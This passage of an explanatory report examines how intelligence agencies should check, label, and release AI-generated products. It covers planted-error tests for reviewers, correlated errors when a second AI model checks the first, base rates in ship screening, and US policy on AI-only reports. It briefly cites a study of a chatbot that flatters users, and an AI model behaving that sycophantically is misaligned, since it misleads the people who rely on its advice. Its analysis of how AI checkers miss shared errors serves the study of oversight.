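Fifty errors give only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If the reviewer finds 35, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 81 percent. Finding 350 of 500 would narrow that range to between 66 and 74 percent. An agency could reach 500 errors sooner by pooling results from a whole team, though it would then learn less about each person.

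The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors get through. If a reviewer who catches 70 percent of planted errors finds 14 real ones in a month, there were probably about 20, and 6 went out. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find and the reviewer catches only 40 percent of them, there were about 35, and 21 went out. The most useful planted errors are therefore copies of mistakes the software has made.

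Planted errors should also be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who encounters an error in every third notice will stay alert, but one who encounters an error once a week may not. If an analyst reviews 40 notices a day and one in 40 contains a planted error, testing them on 50 errors takes 50 working days. That is slow, but a faster test with frequent errors would probably overstate the reviewer's ability to catch them.

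Putting false reports into a working intelligence system is dangerous. The missile alarm of November 1979 began when a test scenario entered the live system. The software must stop every planted report from leaving the review queue, even if the reviewer approves it.

### Using a second AI as the checker

An agency without enough reviewers may have a second AI check the first. This makes sense for dull, well-defined work, such as confirming that a cited document exists, contains the quoted words and has the right date. The second AI can also look for contradictions, which it can find without knowing which statement is true. For example, if the first AI's output includes both a
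 claim that the fifth destroyer sailed and a claim that it did not, one of them must be wrong.

Two models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models gave the same answer when both were wrong, and found substantially more overlap between accurate models and between models from the same developer. An agency that chooses the two best models available may therefore get two that make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two different kinds of AI judge on grading tasks and found that their errors were correlated too, even with each company's higher-tier model. Checking for contradictions does not catch these shared errors because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, two models that consistently give the same false answer do not contradict each other.

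Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and a second AI checks them and misses one false claim in ten. If its errors were independent of the first model's, 10 false claims would get through. But if 50 of the 100 are mistakes that both models make, the second AI misses all 50 and 5 of the others, so 55 get through. A third AI that makes the same 50 mistakes would catch nearly all of the 5 and none of the 50. About 50 false claims would then remain, while an agency that assumed the errors were independent would expect about one.

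Pfaff recommends combining several AI models with human judgment so that analysts do not all arrive at the same answer. The evidence on shared errors suggests that human judgment matters more than the number of models, provided the human forms a separate view. It also helps to use models that read different evidence. A model that reads a radar image can produce a different result from one that reads a photograph for reasons unrelated to their training, much as NORAD's separate sensors contradicted its screens.

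Staff can test an AI checker with planted errors, as they would a person, and much faster. The test should use mistakes made by the model being checked, because invented errors could leave out the kinds of mistake that both models make. A checker that found 48 of 50 invented errors might find only half of the real ones.

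## What a commander or official should ask on receiving the product

A commander who receives a machine-generated product can't repeat an analyst's review. There may be only minutes to decide, and the images and intercepts are usually on somebody else's computer. But the commander can question whoever delivered the product, and six questions cover most of the errors described so far:

1. Which steps did a machine do?
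2. Who checked the central claim, and against what?
3. Is there a second source that does not depend on the same machine output?
4. How old are the data?
5. How often is this system wrong on this kind of question?
6. What would we expect to see if the report were false?

### What each answer changes

Suppose a system screens merchant ships using their manifests, routes and ownership records. A fleet commander receives a notice that a freighter is probably carrying missile parts. The commander can have the ship boarded, have it followed or do nothing.

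The first question helps the commander work out where a mistake is most likely. If the system picked out the freighter and an analyst read the manifest, the claim about the cargo depends on the analyst. If an analyst picked out the freighter but a chatbot read the manifest, the claim depends on the chatbot, as it did with the Chinese ship. If software only put an analyst's finished text into the standard format, the commander can treat the notice much like any other report.

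The answer to the second question should include who checked the claim and what evidence they used. "Lieutenant Shah compared the manifest with the port's loading records" is a good answer. If the answer is "the watch team looked it over", the commander should treat the claim as unchecked and ask how long a proper check would take.

A second source can do more than anything else to justify action, unless it relies on the same notice as the first. If the duty officer says that three reports agree, somebody needs to trace each one to its source.

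The age of the data matters more when the facts can change quickly. A three-month-old picture of an airfield probably still shows the correct runway length, but probably not the aircraft that are there now. The freighter's manifest may date from three weeks ago, and the ship may have loaded more cargo at two ports since. Software may have written the notice only minutes ago, so the commander needs the date of the evidence itself. Old evidence is usually a reason to look again, and a commander can often order a new picture.

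People rarely think to ask the last question, because they tend to look for support for a claim. If the freighter were carrying ordinary pump parts, a real factory would probably have ordered them. If an analyst has searched for such a buyer and found none, the notice is more credible. If nobody has searched, the commander can ask for a search. Sometimes the question exposes weak evidence. A photograph of crates on deck doesn't help if missile parts and pump parts come in the same crates. NORAD's staff applied the same test when they checked other sensors during the missile alarms of 1979 and 1980.

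### Why most flagged ships are innocent

The question about error rates needs the most care, because a truthful answer can be very misleading. Suppose 1 ship in 10,000 carries a forbidden cargo. The system flags 95 percent of those ships and 1 percent of the rest. If it screens a million ships, these are the results:

| | Carrying the cargo | Not carrying it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
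| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| All ships | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged ships carry the cargo, so a flagged ship has about a 0.9 percent chance of carrying it. The system wrongly flags only a small share of innocent ships, but there are so many innocent ships that false alarms far outnumber real finds.

An official will learn much more by asking how many of the last hundred flagged ships turned out to have the cargo than by asking how accurate the system is overall. Here the answer would be about one. The system is 99 percent accurate, since it classifies 989,996 of the million ships correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would be 99.99 percent accurate. An agency may not know how many of the flagged ships had the cargo, because navies inspect few of the ships that such a system flags. In that case "we don't know" is the right answer,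 and the commander should not accept an overall accuracy figure instead.

The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a ship is carrying the cargo from 0.01 percent to 0.9 percent. An unflagged ship has only about a 1 in 200,000 chance. A 0.9 percent chance justifies having an analyst read the manifest or a satellite take a picture, but not sending armed people aboard.

The commander should also ask why the system screened this ship. Suppose it came from a port where, according to good evidence, 1 in 20 departing ships carries the cargo. The same flag from the same system would then mean an 83 percent chance that this ship carries it. That figure holds only if the system did not already use the port in deciding to flag the ship. Otherwise, the calculation counts the same evidence twice.

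The error rate also has to come from similar cases. A system tested on large container ships may do much worse on small freighters with handwritten manifests.

### What further evidence would justify a boarding

Odds make it easier to see how much more evidence the commander needs. Before screening, the odds that a ship carries the cargo are 1 to 9,999. A ship with the cargo is 95 times as likely to be flagged as one without it, so a flag raises the odds to 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105. Each further piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds in the same way.

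| Evidence in addition to the flag | How many times as likely if the cargo is aboard | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9% |
| A second report based on the flag | 1 | 0.9% |
| A second model that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1.9 | 1.8% |
| An intercepted call about the cargo | 20 | 16% |
| A photograph of the crates being loaded at a missile factory's dock | 50 | 32% |
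| Both the call and the photograph | 1,000 | 90% |

A commander who wanted to be 90 percent sure before boarding would need both the call and the photograph. The second model would raise the chance to only 47 percent even if its errors were independent of the first model's, and models often make the same mistakes.

These numbers are invented, and no briefer can say that a phone call is exactly 20 times as likely. The call and the photograph also may not be fully independent. If the analyst who interpreted the photograph had already heard the call, 50 is probably too high. But the calculation shows that one fairly good piece of evidence may not be enough when the thing in question is very rare.

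At 16 percent, it would make sense for the commander to follow the freighter and ask the authorities at its next port to inspect it, rather than board it or ignore it. This is much less likely to start a fight than boarding.

### How people react when they learn that AI was involved

Whitworth hoped that a label would lead recipients to ask questions. Experiments suggest that people may instead trust the product less without examining it, or hardly react.

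The best-known experiments are about trust in the person who used AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, on tasks from communications and analytics to art. People who disclosed that they had used AI were consistently trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and that clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent. Trust fell even when people were told that a human had reviewed the AI's output, and it fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

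Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, found that people saw those who disclosed AI use as less typical in how they worked, less committed and less authentic. These judgments don't apply to an image model, and a commander has little reason to care about them when deciding whether a count of bombers is right. But the loss of trust matters for reports like the one about the Chinese ship, because it gives analysts a reason to hide their use of a chatbot. Schilke and Reimann warn that it can encourage people to conceal AI use and penalize those who follow the rules.

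AI labels have had mixed effects on trust in the content itself. In two experiments with more than 4,000 people, described in UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the stories were true or false. In a study described by The Debrief, 433 people rated health posts, and a label made accurate posts seem less credible but often made false ones seem more credible.

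Labels can also affect how people judge material that has no label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people saw news posts with images. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims posted with them. But people also became more hesitant about true claims with labeled images, and more likely to believe false claims with unlabeled human-made images. NGA's label could likewise make readers more likely to trust reports without it, including an outdated database entry that a person typed in.

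Other labels changed very little. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages. The messages were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-generated, even though most participants believed the label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that tended to flatter users. Among 2,610 people, a plain notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect. Stronger warnings made people think slightly worse of the chatbot but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A commander could likewise express doubts about a machine's report and still act on it.

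The most encouraging result comes from a small experiment. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people news articles and let them spend tokens, which they believed were limited, to see an article's source. People checked sources more often when a one-line notice disclosed the use of AI, and more often still when the notice was detailed. Only the detailed notice lowered their trust. For intelligence, some loss of trust would be acceptable in exchange for more checking. However, participants said they looked at a source mainly because the topic interested them, so an official with little interest in the topic might not check.

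These experiments used news stories rather than intelligence reports, and their readers were not commanders or ministers. Evidence from the military is more limited, but it suggests that officers care about more than whether AI was involved. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets responded to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, but civilians of similar age and education hardly did, perhaps partly because of the cadets' training.

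### Discarding sound reports and ignoring familiar labels

Suppose a commander receives 100 reports labeled unchecked, of which 80 are true, and discards 30 because of the label alone. On average, those 30 will include 24 true reports and 6 false ones. That leaves 56 true reports and 14 false ones, so the commander has fewer true reports, and 20 percent of the remaining reports are false, the same share as before.

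Suppose the commander instead asks the six questions and, based on the answers, discards 12 of the false reports and 4 of the true ones. Only 8 of the remaining 84 are false, or about 10 percent. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the underlying point that a label puts an item in a category but doesn't provide evidence about that particular item. The commander has to get that evidence from the answers.

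The opposite mistake is to stop noticing the label. A commander who sees the same matrix every morning could plausibly do this, but there is little direct evidence. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a secondary-school student's survey of 52 people, suggests that readers tune out familiar AI disclaimers. However, the survey did not follow anyone over time, and the position of the disclaimer made no significant difference. Its measure of the disclaimer's influence is also doubtful, because participants who saw no disclaimer still rated that influence at 3.12 out of 5.

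An agency could easily test its labeling by having a staff member occasionally ask the official, after a morning briefing, which items nobody had checked. If the official can't say, either the label is badly designed or the official has stopped reading it.

A commander can also require staff to ask these questions before certain decisions, such as a boarding or an airstrike. Staff would then ask them even if nobody had looked at the label. They would also ask the same questions about reports by human analysts, and doing so might have helped before the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade.

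### Who can answer when no analyst wrote the product

Senior officials usually put their questions to a briefer, who presents the intelligence in person, or to a duty officer at a headquarters, rather than calling the agency themselves. If software wrote and sent the report, the briefer or duty officer has no author to call, so the agency has to make the answers available in advance.

| The recipient wants to know | The briefer or duty officer must be able to retrieve |
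|---|---|
| What the machine did | the record of each production step, including any prompt |
| Who checked the claim | the reviewer's name, phone number and the version they approved |
| Whether another source supports it | the original source behind each report on the subject |
| How old the data are | the time of collection for each source |
| How often the system is wrong | test results for this version on similar cases, and how its recent findings turned out |
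| What would be different if it were false | an analyst on call who can open the evidence |

The last row requires a person, because no file can contain the answer to every question an official might ask. The analyst on call must know the subject and have access to the evidence, but doesn't need to have seen the report. A briefer who can't reach anyone should say that the claim is unchecked and how long a check would take.

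Answering recipients' questions need not take many people. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 unchecked products a day, recipients ask about 20 of them, and each question takes an analyst half an hour. That is 10 hours of work a day, compared with 200 hours to review every product for 12 minutes. But this approach depends on recipients asking about the products that most need checking, and they may not recognize a mistake that an analyst would have noticed.

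The British study by Hughes and colleagues for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute helps show what officials need from a briefer. It drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people and on the exercise with 16 senior officials. The officials thought it essential to have a technical expert in the room. Those who knew more about AI dominated the discussion, and those who knew less were shut out of parts of it. One official said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

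Hughes and colleagues recommend a main report that someone with no technical background can understand, with further details about the system available on request. They also propose short, optional briefings by experts immediately before important decisions that depend on AI. In a study by Prajod and colleagues, most readers who preferred a one-line notice also wanted a way to get more detail.

The study proposes that analysts reduce technical measures of a model to two, accuracy and consistency over time, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. A single rating is easy to brief, but if it described the model in general, it could mislead an official in the same way as "99 percent accurate". The briefer should be able to say how likely this particular claim is to be true, which also depends on how rare the thing being reported is. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government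 laboratory, noted in July 2025 that it was still unclear how analysts themselves use the uncertainty estimates that AI models provide.

Officials who get their intelligence from a screen may have no briefer. For example, a commander who sees a ship marked in red on Maven Smart System's shared view may have nobody nearby who knows why it is red. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that very high-quality graphics can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports, and proposes showing uncertainty through overlays and pop-ups. A pop-up for the ship could give the date of the evidence, the reviewer's name, the system's record on similar ships and the on-call analyst's phone number.

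## When to send a product before anyone has checked it

An analyst who takes 12 minutes to check a notice delays it by 12 minutes. The delay hardly matters for a count of destroyers in port, but it may matter a great deal for a missile launcher that has just left its garage, because the launcher can be under trees by the time the notice arrives. The agency has to decide in advance which products may go out before they are checked and which must wait.

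### The case for sending at once

The United States has had a channel for urgent, unevaluated intelligence since the 1950s. A CRITIC is a message about a foreign development that may need the president's immediate attention, and it goes ahead of other traffic. The National Security Agency's history *DID ANYONE TELL THE PRESIDENT* recounts that a committee wanted such information to reach the president within ten minutes of someone recognizing it as critical. President Eisenhower accepted the recommendation in August 1958, although no communications system at the time could meet the deadline. Aftergood's *DNI Issues Directive on “Critical Information”* (2015) shows that the category still existed in 2015, when the director of national intelligence issued a new directive on it. In oredigger61's *Chaos Theory*, a former investigator for the congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September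 2001 describes the information in a CRITIC as "by nature raw and unevaluated".

The ten minutes start only when somebody recognizes what the information means. If nobody opens an image for six hours, the delay doesn't break the deadline, but the president still gets the news six hours late. Software can shorten that delay. Whitworth said in 2024 that NGA was training models to detect anomalies "while we might be asleep or while we're not looking at a particular image", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024).

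There are also far more images than analysts can review. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has added more than 200 in recent years and expects the growth to exceed what human operators can handle (NRO, 2026). In AFCEA's *Terabytes From Space* (2025), Whitworth worried about images "falling on the cutting room floor". Gina Hurtado, who manages NGA's ASPEN program, said at a July 2026 event that organizations now generate far more detections than their analysts can validate (summarized in the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation's *Mission Focus*).

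For most detections, the alternative to an unchecked report is no report. This is a better argument for sending unchecked reports than urgency, because it applies even when nothing is urgent. But it only shows that somebody should use the detections, and an analyst can search through them without the president receiving a copy.

Some of the pressure to send products unchecked comes from the military's own plans. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that Army leaders want units to be able to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If a cell of 20 people split that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, too little for a 12-minute check. But that could equally be a reason to make fewer decisions rather than skip the check.

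### The case for waiting

Breaking Defense reported that even Whitworth made exceptions for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, where a human may need to double-check the model. He had earlier told The Cipher Brief that warning and positive identification were a "no-fail mission", and had warned reporters in 2024 that a wrong identification could lead to an apology on behalf of the nation.

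The work is also hard for a machine. A face fills about 80 percent of a passport-gate camera's view, by Whitworth's estimate, while the object NGA wants to identify takes up about 0.02 percent of a satellite image. Its owners are often trying to hide it.

Taken literally, Whitworth's exceptions would cover most of NGA's work. Two weeks before suggesting them, Whitworth had told a conference that "warning, targeting, and safety are what we do". If all three always needed a check, the agency could send out little unchecked except maps and routine counts. But Whitworth said only that a model "may" need one, and probably meant that software should pass doubtful or dangerous cases to a person and send out the rest unchecked. Bredenkamp, who now runs NGA, was no more specific in May 2026, saying that humans remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" (Breaking Defense).

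A true warning can lose its value within minutes, which is a reason to send it before anyone has checked it. But an unchecked warning may be false, and could start a war. During the missile alarm of June 1980, bomber crews had their engines running before anyone had established that there was no attack.

In navigation, it makes sense to send hazard reports at once but to have a person check any report that a route is clear before sending it. If a model falsely reports an uncharted underwater mountain ahead of a submarine, the submarine makes a detour, but if the model misses a real one, the submarine may hit it.

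In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) calculated how much more readily all-clears should be checked than alarms in a similar case, a model that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a dangerous day is 100 times as bad as having an expert review the prediction, and that a false alarm is three times as bad as a review. If the expert is always right, the expert should review an all-clear that has more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but an alarm only if that chance is above 33 percent.

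### A rule for choosing

Four quantities are enough for a simple rule:

- *p* is the chance that the report is true.
- *c* is the share of false reports that a check would catch.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a false report.
- *D* is the loss from the delay if the report is true.

If the agency sends the report at once, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it checks first, some false reports still get through, and the true ones arrive late, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L* + *pD*. Checking first is better when

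(1 − *p*)*cL* > *pD*.

The left side is the harm a check prevents, and the right side is the harm the delay causes. *L* and *D* can be in any units, as long as they are the same.

Suppose the report about the missile launcher has an 80 percent chance of being true, a check would catch 75 percent of errors, and delaying a true report would cause a loss of 10. If acting on a false report would cause a loss of 100, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.75 × 100 = 15 and causes one of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the agency should check first. If acting on a false report would cause a loss of only 20, the check prevents an expected loss of 3 and still causes one of 8, so the agency should send the report and mark it as unchecked.

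With this reviewer, the answer depends on how much worse a false action is than a delay, and on how reliable the reports are:

| Chance that the report is true | Check first if acting on a false report is at least this many times as bad as the delay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 5.3 |
| 95% | 25 |
| 99% | 132 |

A very reliable model can justify sending even fairly dangerous reports unchecked. But *p* has to be the chance that this kind of report is true. For the ships flagged by the 99-percent-accurate screening system, that chance was only 0.9 percent.

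A faster check can also make checking first the better choice. If the agency keeps an analyst on call with the evidence already open, the loss from delay might be 2 rather than 10. In the case where a false action causes a loss of 20, the check still prevents a loss of 3 but now causes one of only 1.6. NORAD's separate sensors provided a fast check in 1979 and 1980. For warning, making the check faster is probably more useful than arguing about whether to skip it.

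### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also stop true reports. Suppose the reviewer wrongly stops one true report in ten, and losing a true report altogether does 100 units of harm. The expected harm from checking is then 0.8 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) = 15.2, just above the 15 that the check prevents, so checking first no longer reduces expected harm. Yu and colleagues prove that passing cases to a reviewer makes the final answers more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. In their main test, the reviewer had to be correct about 93 percent of the time.

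An agency can measure how its reviewers perform by recording what they do with each product. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes counting the errors reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change and the cases they pass to someone else. Lonkar writes about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the same four counts would work for ship detections.

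The rule also treats each report as if it were the only one, but 20 others wait while an analyst checks the launcher report. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the harm caused by this delay to a model of review and finds that when reviewers are scarce, a draft must have a higher risk of error to be worth checking.

Nobody can put a reliable number on some losses. An official could not have said whether the loss from boarding the Chinese ship by mistake would be 1,000 or 100,000. But the decision does not always require an exact number. In the launcher example, sending the product unchecked and checking it first have the same expected loss when a false action loses about 53, so an official who is sure that the true figure is higher can order a check without knowing how much higher. In missile warning, however, both a false reaction and a late one could be catastrophic, and small changes in the guesses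 would reverse the answer. Officials need to settle the missile-warning procedure beforehand, because a duty officer cannot estimate the losses from nuclear war during an alert.

Finally, the agency may not know what the recipient will do. The same report could lead one commander to launch a drone and another to launch a missile. The loss from a false report depends on the action taken, so the agency should apply the rule separately to each use it permits.

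### Sharing out the checks

Suppose software produces 10,000 detections a day and an analyst can check 400 in an eight-hour shift, spending 72 seconds on each. Checking them all takes 25 analysts every day, so an agency whose staff each work 220 days a year would need to employ about 41. If each check took 12 minutes, the agency would need 250 analysts a day. If the software produced a million detections a day, it would need 2,500 analysts a day even at 72 seconds a check.

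Even a small staff shortage causes growing delays, because the backlog increases every day. With 24 analysts, 400 detections are left over each day. After a month the backlog is 12,000, and if the analysts take the oldest first, a new detection waits more than a day. The agency would be paying for nearly full review, but its products would be out of date when they arrived.

There are ways to use analysts that take less of their time. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 detections are false, the errors are spread evenly across the different kinds of detection, and an analyst recognizes every error. Suppose also that 1,200 of the detections could lead to the use of force, a warning or a change of course.

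| What the agency checks | Analysts per day | False detections found | False detections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25 | 500 | 0 |
| The 1,200 with serious consequences | 3 | 60 | 440 |
| A random sample of 400 | 1 | 20 | 480 |

Checking by consequence focuses effort on the detections that the rule ranks as most harmful to get wrong. Its weakness is that software usually has to sort the detections first. If the software labels a warship as a fishing boat, it sorts the detection as harmless and nobody checks it.

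Checking a random sample catches few of the errors but shows how common they are. Finding 20 errors in 400 detections suggests an error rate of 5 percent, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 2.1 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 2.9 and 7.1 percent, or roughly 290 to 710 false detections a day out of 10,000. If the analyst catches only three quarters of the errors in the sample, the best estimate rises to 6.7 percent. The margin assumes that the 400 detections are largely independent. If half of them came from one cloudy image, the sample would contain much less information.

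If the analyst found no errors in a sample of 400 detections, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.75 percent, or 75 false detections among the day's 10,000. Lonkar points out that finding no errors does not mean there is no risk, and argues for separate limits on the most serious errors so that a good average cannot hide them. A sample of 400 may reveal almost nothing about those errors. If only 40 of the day's detections are missile launchers, for example, the sample will include one or two on average.

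The best arrangement is probably to check everything with serious consequences and a random sample of the rest. In the example, that takes four analysts instead of 25, and the sample would eventually reveal warships that had been classed as harmless.

Hurtado has proposed another way to divide the work, in which one model detects objects, a second validates them, and analysts review only the higher-confidence results. This would save analysts from looking at thousands of doubtful detections. But research on when to involve a person, including the work by Yu and colleagues, usually starts by sending people the model's low-confidence cases. The right choice depends on what happens to those cases. If the agency discards them, Hurtado's arrangement produces fewer false reports but could miss a well-hidden launcher, which the model is likely to detect only with low confidence.

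### Testing the model instead of each product

An agency that can't check every product can test the model before using it. Staff run the model on images whose contents they already know and count its mistakes. If 95 percent of its launcher detections are right, the agency can use that figure for *p*. But the test can't identify which of tomorrow's detections will be wrong, so someone has to look at a detection to know whether it is right.

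NGA has set up a program for approving models, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". An accredited model has therefore come from a process that NGA considers sound. It may still mistake a tanker for a warship, and accreditation does not require anyone to check its individual outputs.

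By May 2025, nine months after the launch, NGA had accredited two models, one used in NGA Maven and the other developed by another intelligence agency. The program matters more now that NGA wants outside companies to supply its models. Brett Markham, the deputy director, said in May 2026 that NGA "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models itself. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported that a campaign to accredit computer vision models would run until 21 July.

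Accreditation involves the same tradeoff between speed and checking, but for whole models rather than single products. Whitworth did not want a process "where everyone sits and waits", as they do for the security approval that government software needs before use. Slow accreditation keeps a better model away from analysts, but if the review is careless, the same flaw gets into thousands of products.

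NGA's public claims about accuracy are of little use to a recipient. When NGA compares Maven's models with human performance, it does not name the objects, the images or the people involved. A model might well beat a tired analyst at counting trucks in a desert and lose to a specialist at identifying a launcher under netting. When asked for a report card on AI, Whitworth cited speed, saying the delay in running the models on new images had improved by 80 percent in a year. That shortens the wait for a product, but it can also mean that errors reach the recipient sooner.

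### When a tested model meets new conditions

A test result applies to images like those in the test. If the satellite, the season or the region changes, the error rate can change too.

Yu and colleagues trained a river model on data from one station. It was right 92.7 percent of the time on later data from that station, but its error rate at ten other stations was between 33.6 and 82.8 percent.

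Satellite models have the same problem, though not always so badly. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) compared a model's performance on its original kind of images and on images from a new satellite, Kanyini. Cloud detection was substantially worse on the new images, while flood detection was slightly better. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) found that a crop-mapping model's average accuracy fell as it moved further from the American data used to adapt it. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), object detectors did best on clear pictures of single objects and did poorly on crowded scenes and objects less than 20 pixels across.

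None of these models was military, and NGA's may perform better. But NGA's models, unlike models used on crops, face adversaries who can repaint their launchers once they learn what a model recognizes. The errors would then occur together, in the most important reports.

The check-or-send rule can therefore give a different answer when conditions change. Suppose 95 percent of a model's launcher reports are true in testing, acting on a false report causes a loss of 100, and delaying a true one causes a loss of 10. On average, checking a report would prevent a loss of 3.75 and cause a loss of 9.5, so the agency sends the reports unchecked. Then heavy snow falls and only 60 percent of the reports are true. A check would now prevent a loss of 30 and cause a loss of 6, but an agency still relying on the old test would keep sending the reports unchecked.

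Software can sometimes detect that conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three free tools for doing this with aerial images and found trade-offs between how well they detected changes and how fast they ran. Such a tool could switch a product from automatic release to human review as soon as the images look unfamiliar. However, it may flag everything. Yu and colleagues' detector flagged every day at all ten new stations, so the experts would have had to review all of them. Reviewing everything is safe, but an agency with four analysts could not keep it up for long. It would have to retest the model on local images or stop sending its reports.

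### What an unchecked alert may be used for

The choice is not only between sending a product to everyone and holding it back. An agency can send an alert at once and limit what people may do with it until an analyst has looked. Applying the rule to three uses of the same launcher report, still with an 80 percent chance of being true and a check that catches 75 percent of errors, gives three separate answers:

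| Action | Loss if the report is false | Loss from delay if it is true | Harm a check prevents | Harm a check causes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point a drone's camera at the place | 5 | 10 | 0.75 | 8 | act on the unchecked alert |
| Move nearby troops into shelter | 20 | 40 | 3 | 32 | act on the unchecked alert |
| Strike the launcher | 1,000 | 40 | 150 | 32 | check first |

The drone's video also gives the analyst new evidence to examine before anyone considers a strike. NGA already describes its AI as providing "tip-off and alerts to systems, collectors and analysts", all of which can look again without using force.

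Actions that each use few resources can use a lot in total. If the software sends 100 alerts a day and each occupies a drone for 20 minutes, they use more than 33 hours of flying time. An adversary could exploit this by using plywood launchers to draw drones away from real launchers. The agency may therefore need to limit how many alerts can redirect a sensor, or raise the score a detection needs to redirect one.

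A limit on use also has to work when people are rushed. A line reading "not for targeting" may not stop a hurried officer who sees a launcher on a shared screen. It would be safer for the software to keep a detection off the target list until a named analyst has approved it. Commanders might reasonably want to override this when their own troops are under fire, but an override should require a named person to accept the risk.

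The alert should also give the time by which an analyst will have checked it, so that the commander can decide whether to wait. CRITIC messages offer a model for the follow-up to the alert. *Notes on Critic System*, an early CIA article on the channel, criticized some senders for writing far too much. One message ran to 3,000 groups (roughly equivalent to words), which would have taken at least half an hour to transmit at 100 words a minute. The article recommended sending a series of short messages as the situation developed. In current practice, senders follow the first CRITIC with more detail if necessary, and then with a message that closes or cancels it.

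An unchecked alert needs a correction when it turns out to be wrong. If an alert reports a launcher and an analyst then finds that it is made of plywood, the software can send a cancellation to everyone who received the alert. It cannot reach an official who only heard about the launcher in a meeting, so whoever told the official has to pass on the correction.

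## Which rules apply and how to verify that they are followed

Between October 2024 and June 2026, White House policy required American agencies to warn readers when they sent out a report based solely on AI output. President Trump then withdrew that policy, and the public text of its replacement requires neither a warning nor a check by a person. That leaves agency labels, older intelligence directives and proposals in Congress. Checking whether a label is true will probably require inspecting the agency that issued it.

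### The 2024 rule on AI-only reports

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, set the general aims, and a companion White House document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the detailed rules. The framework prohibited agencies from sending out reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without enough warning for readers to recognize this. As the Arms Control Association pointed out in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, an agency could still send such a report if it gave the warning. NGA's "machine-generated" label would have met the rule.

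The framework also presumed that using AI as the sole means of producing and sending finished intelligence was "high impact". Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators on how it was likely to fail. The agency also needed a way to limit automation bias and had to make clear who was accountable. Its chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year at a time, but had to tell the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies had to list their high-impact uses every year, and departments had to publish the number of waivers.

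The framework called for "appropriate" human oversight but did not require a person to check each AI-only report before it went out. The word "solely" was also ambiguous. An analyst chose the question about the Chinese ship and supplied its manifest, so an agency could have said the resulting report was not based solely on AI and needed no warning.

### What NSPM-11 requires instead

Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That almost certainly includes the framework, which existed to carry out one section of NSM-25. The memorandum doesn't list the other guidance it withdraws, so it is less certain whether it also withdraws ICD 505, the intelligence directive that tells agencies to notify recipients of AI-produced data. Either way, agencies must bring their existing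 policies into line with NSPM-11 and review them every year.

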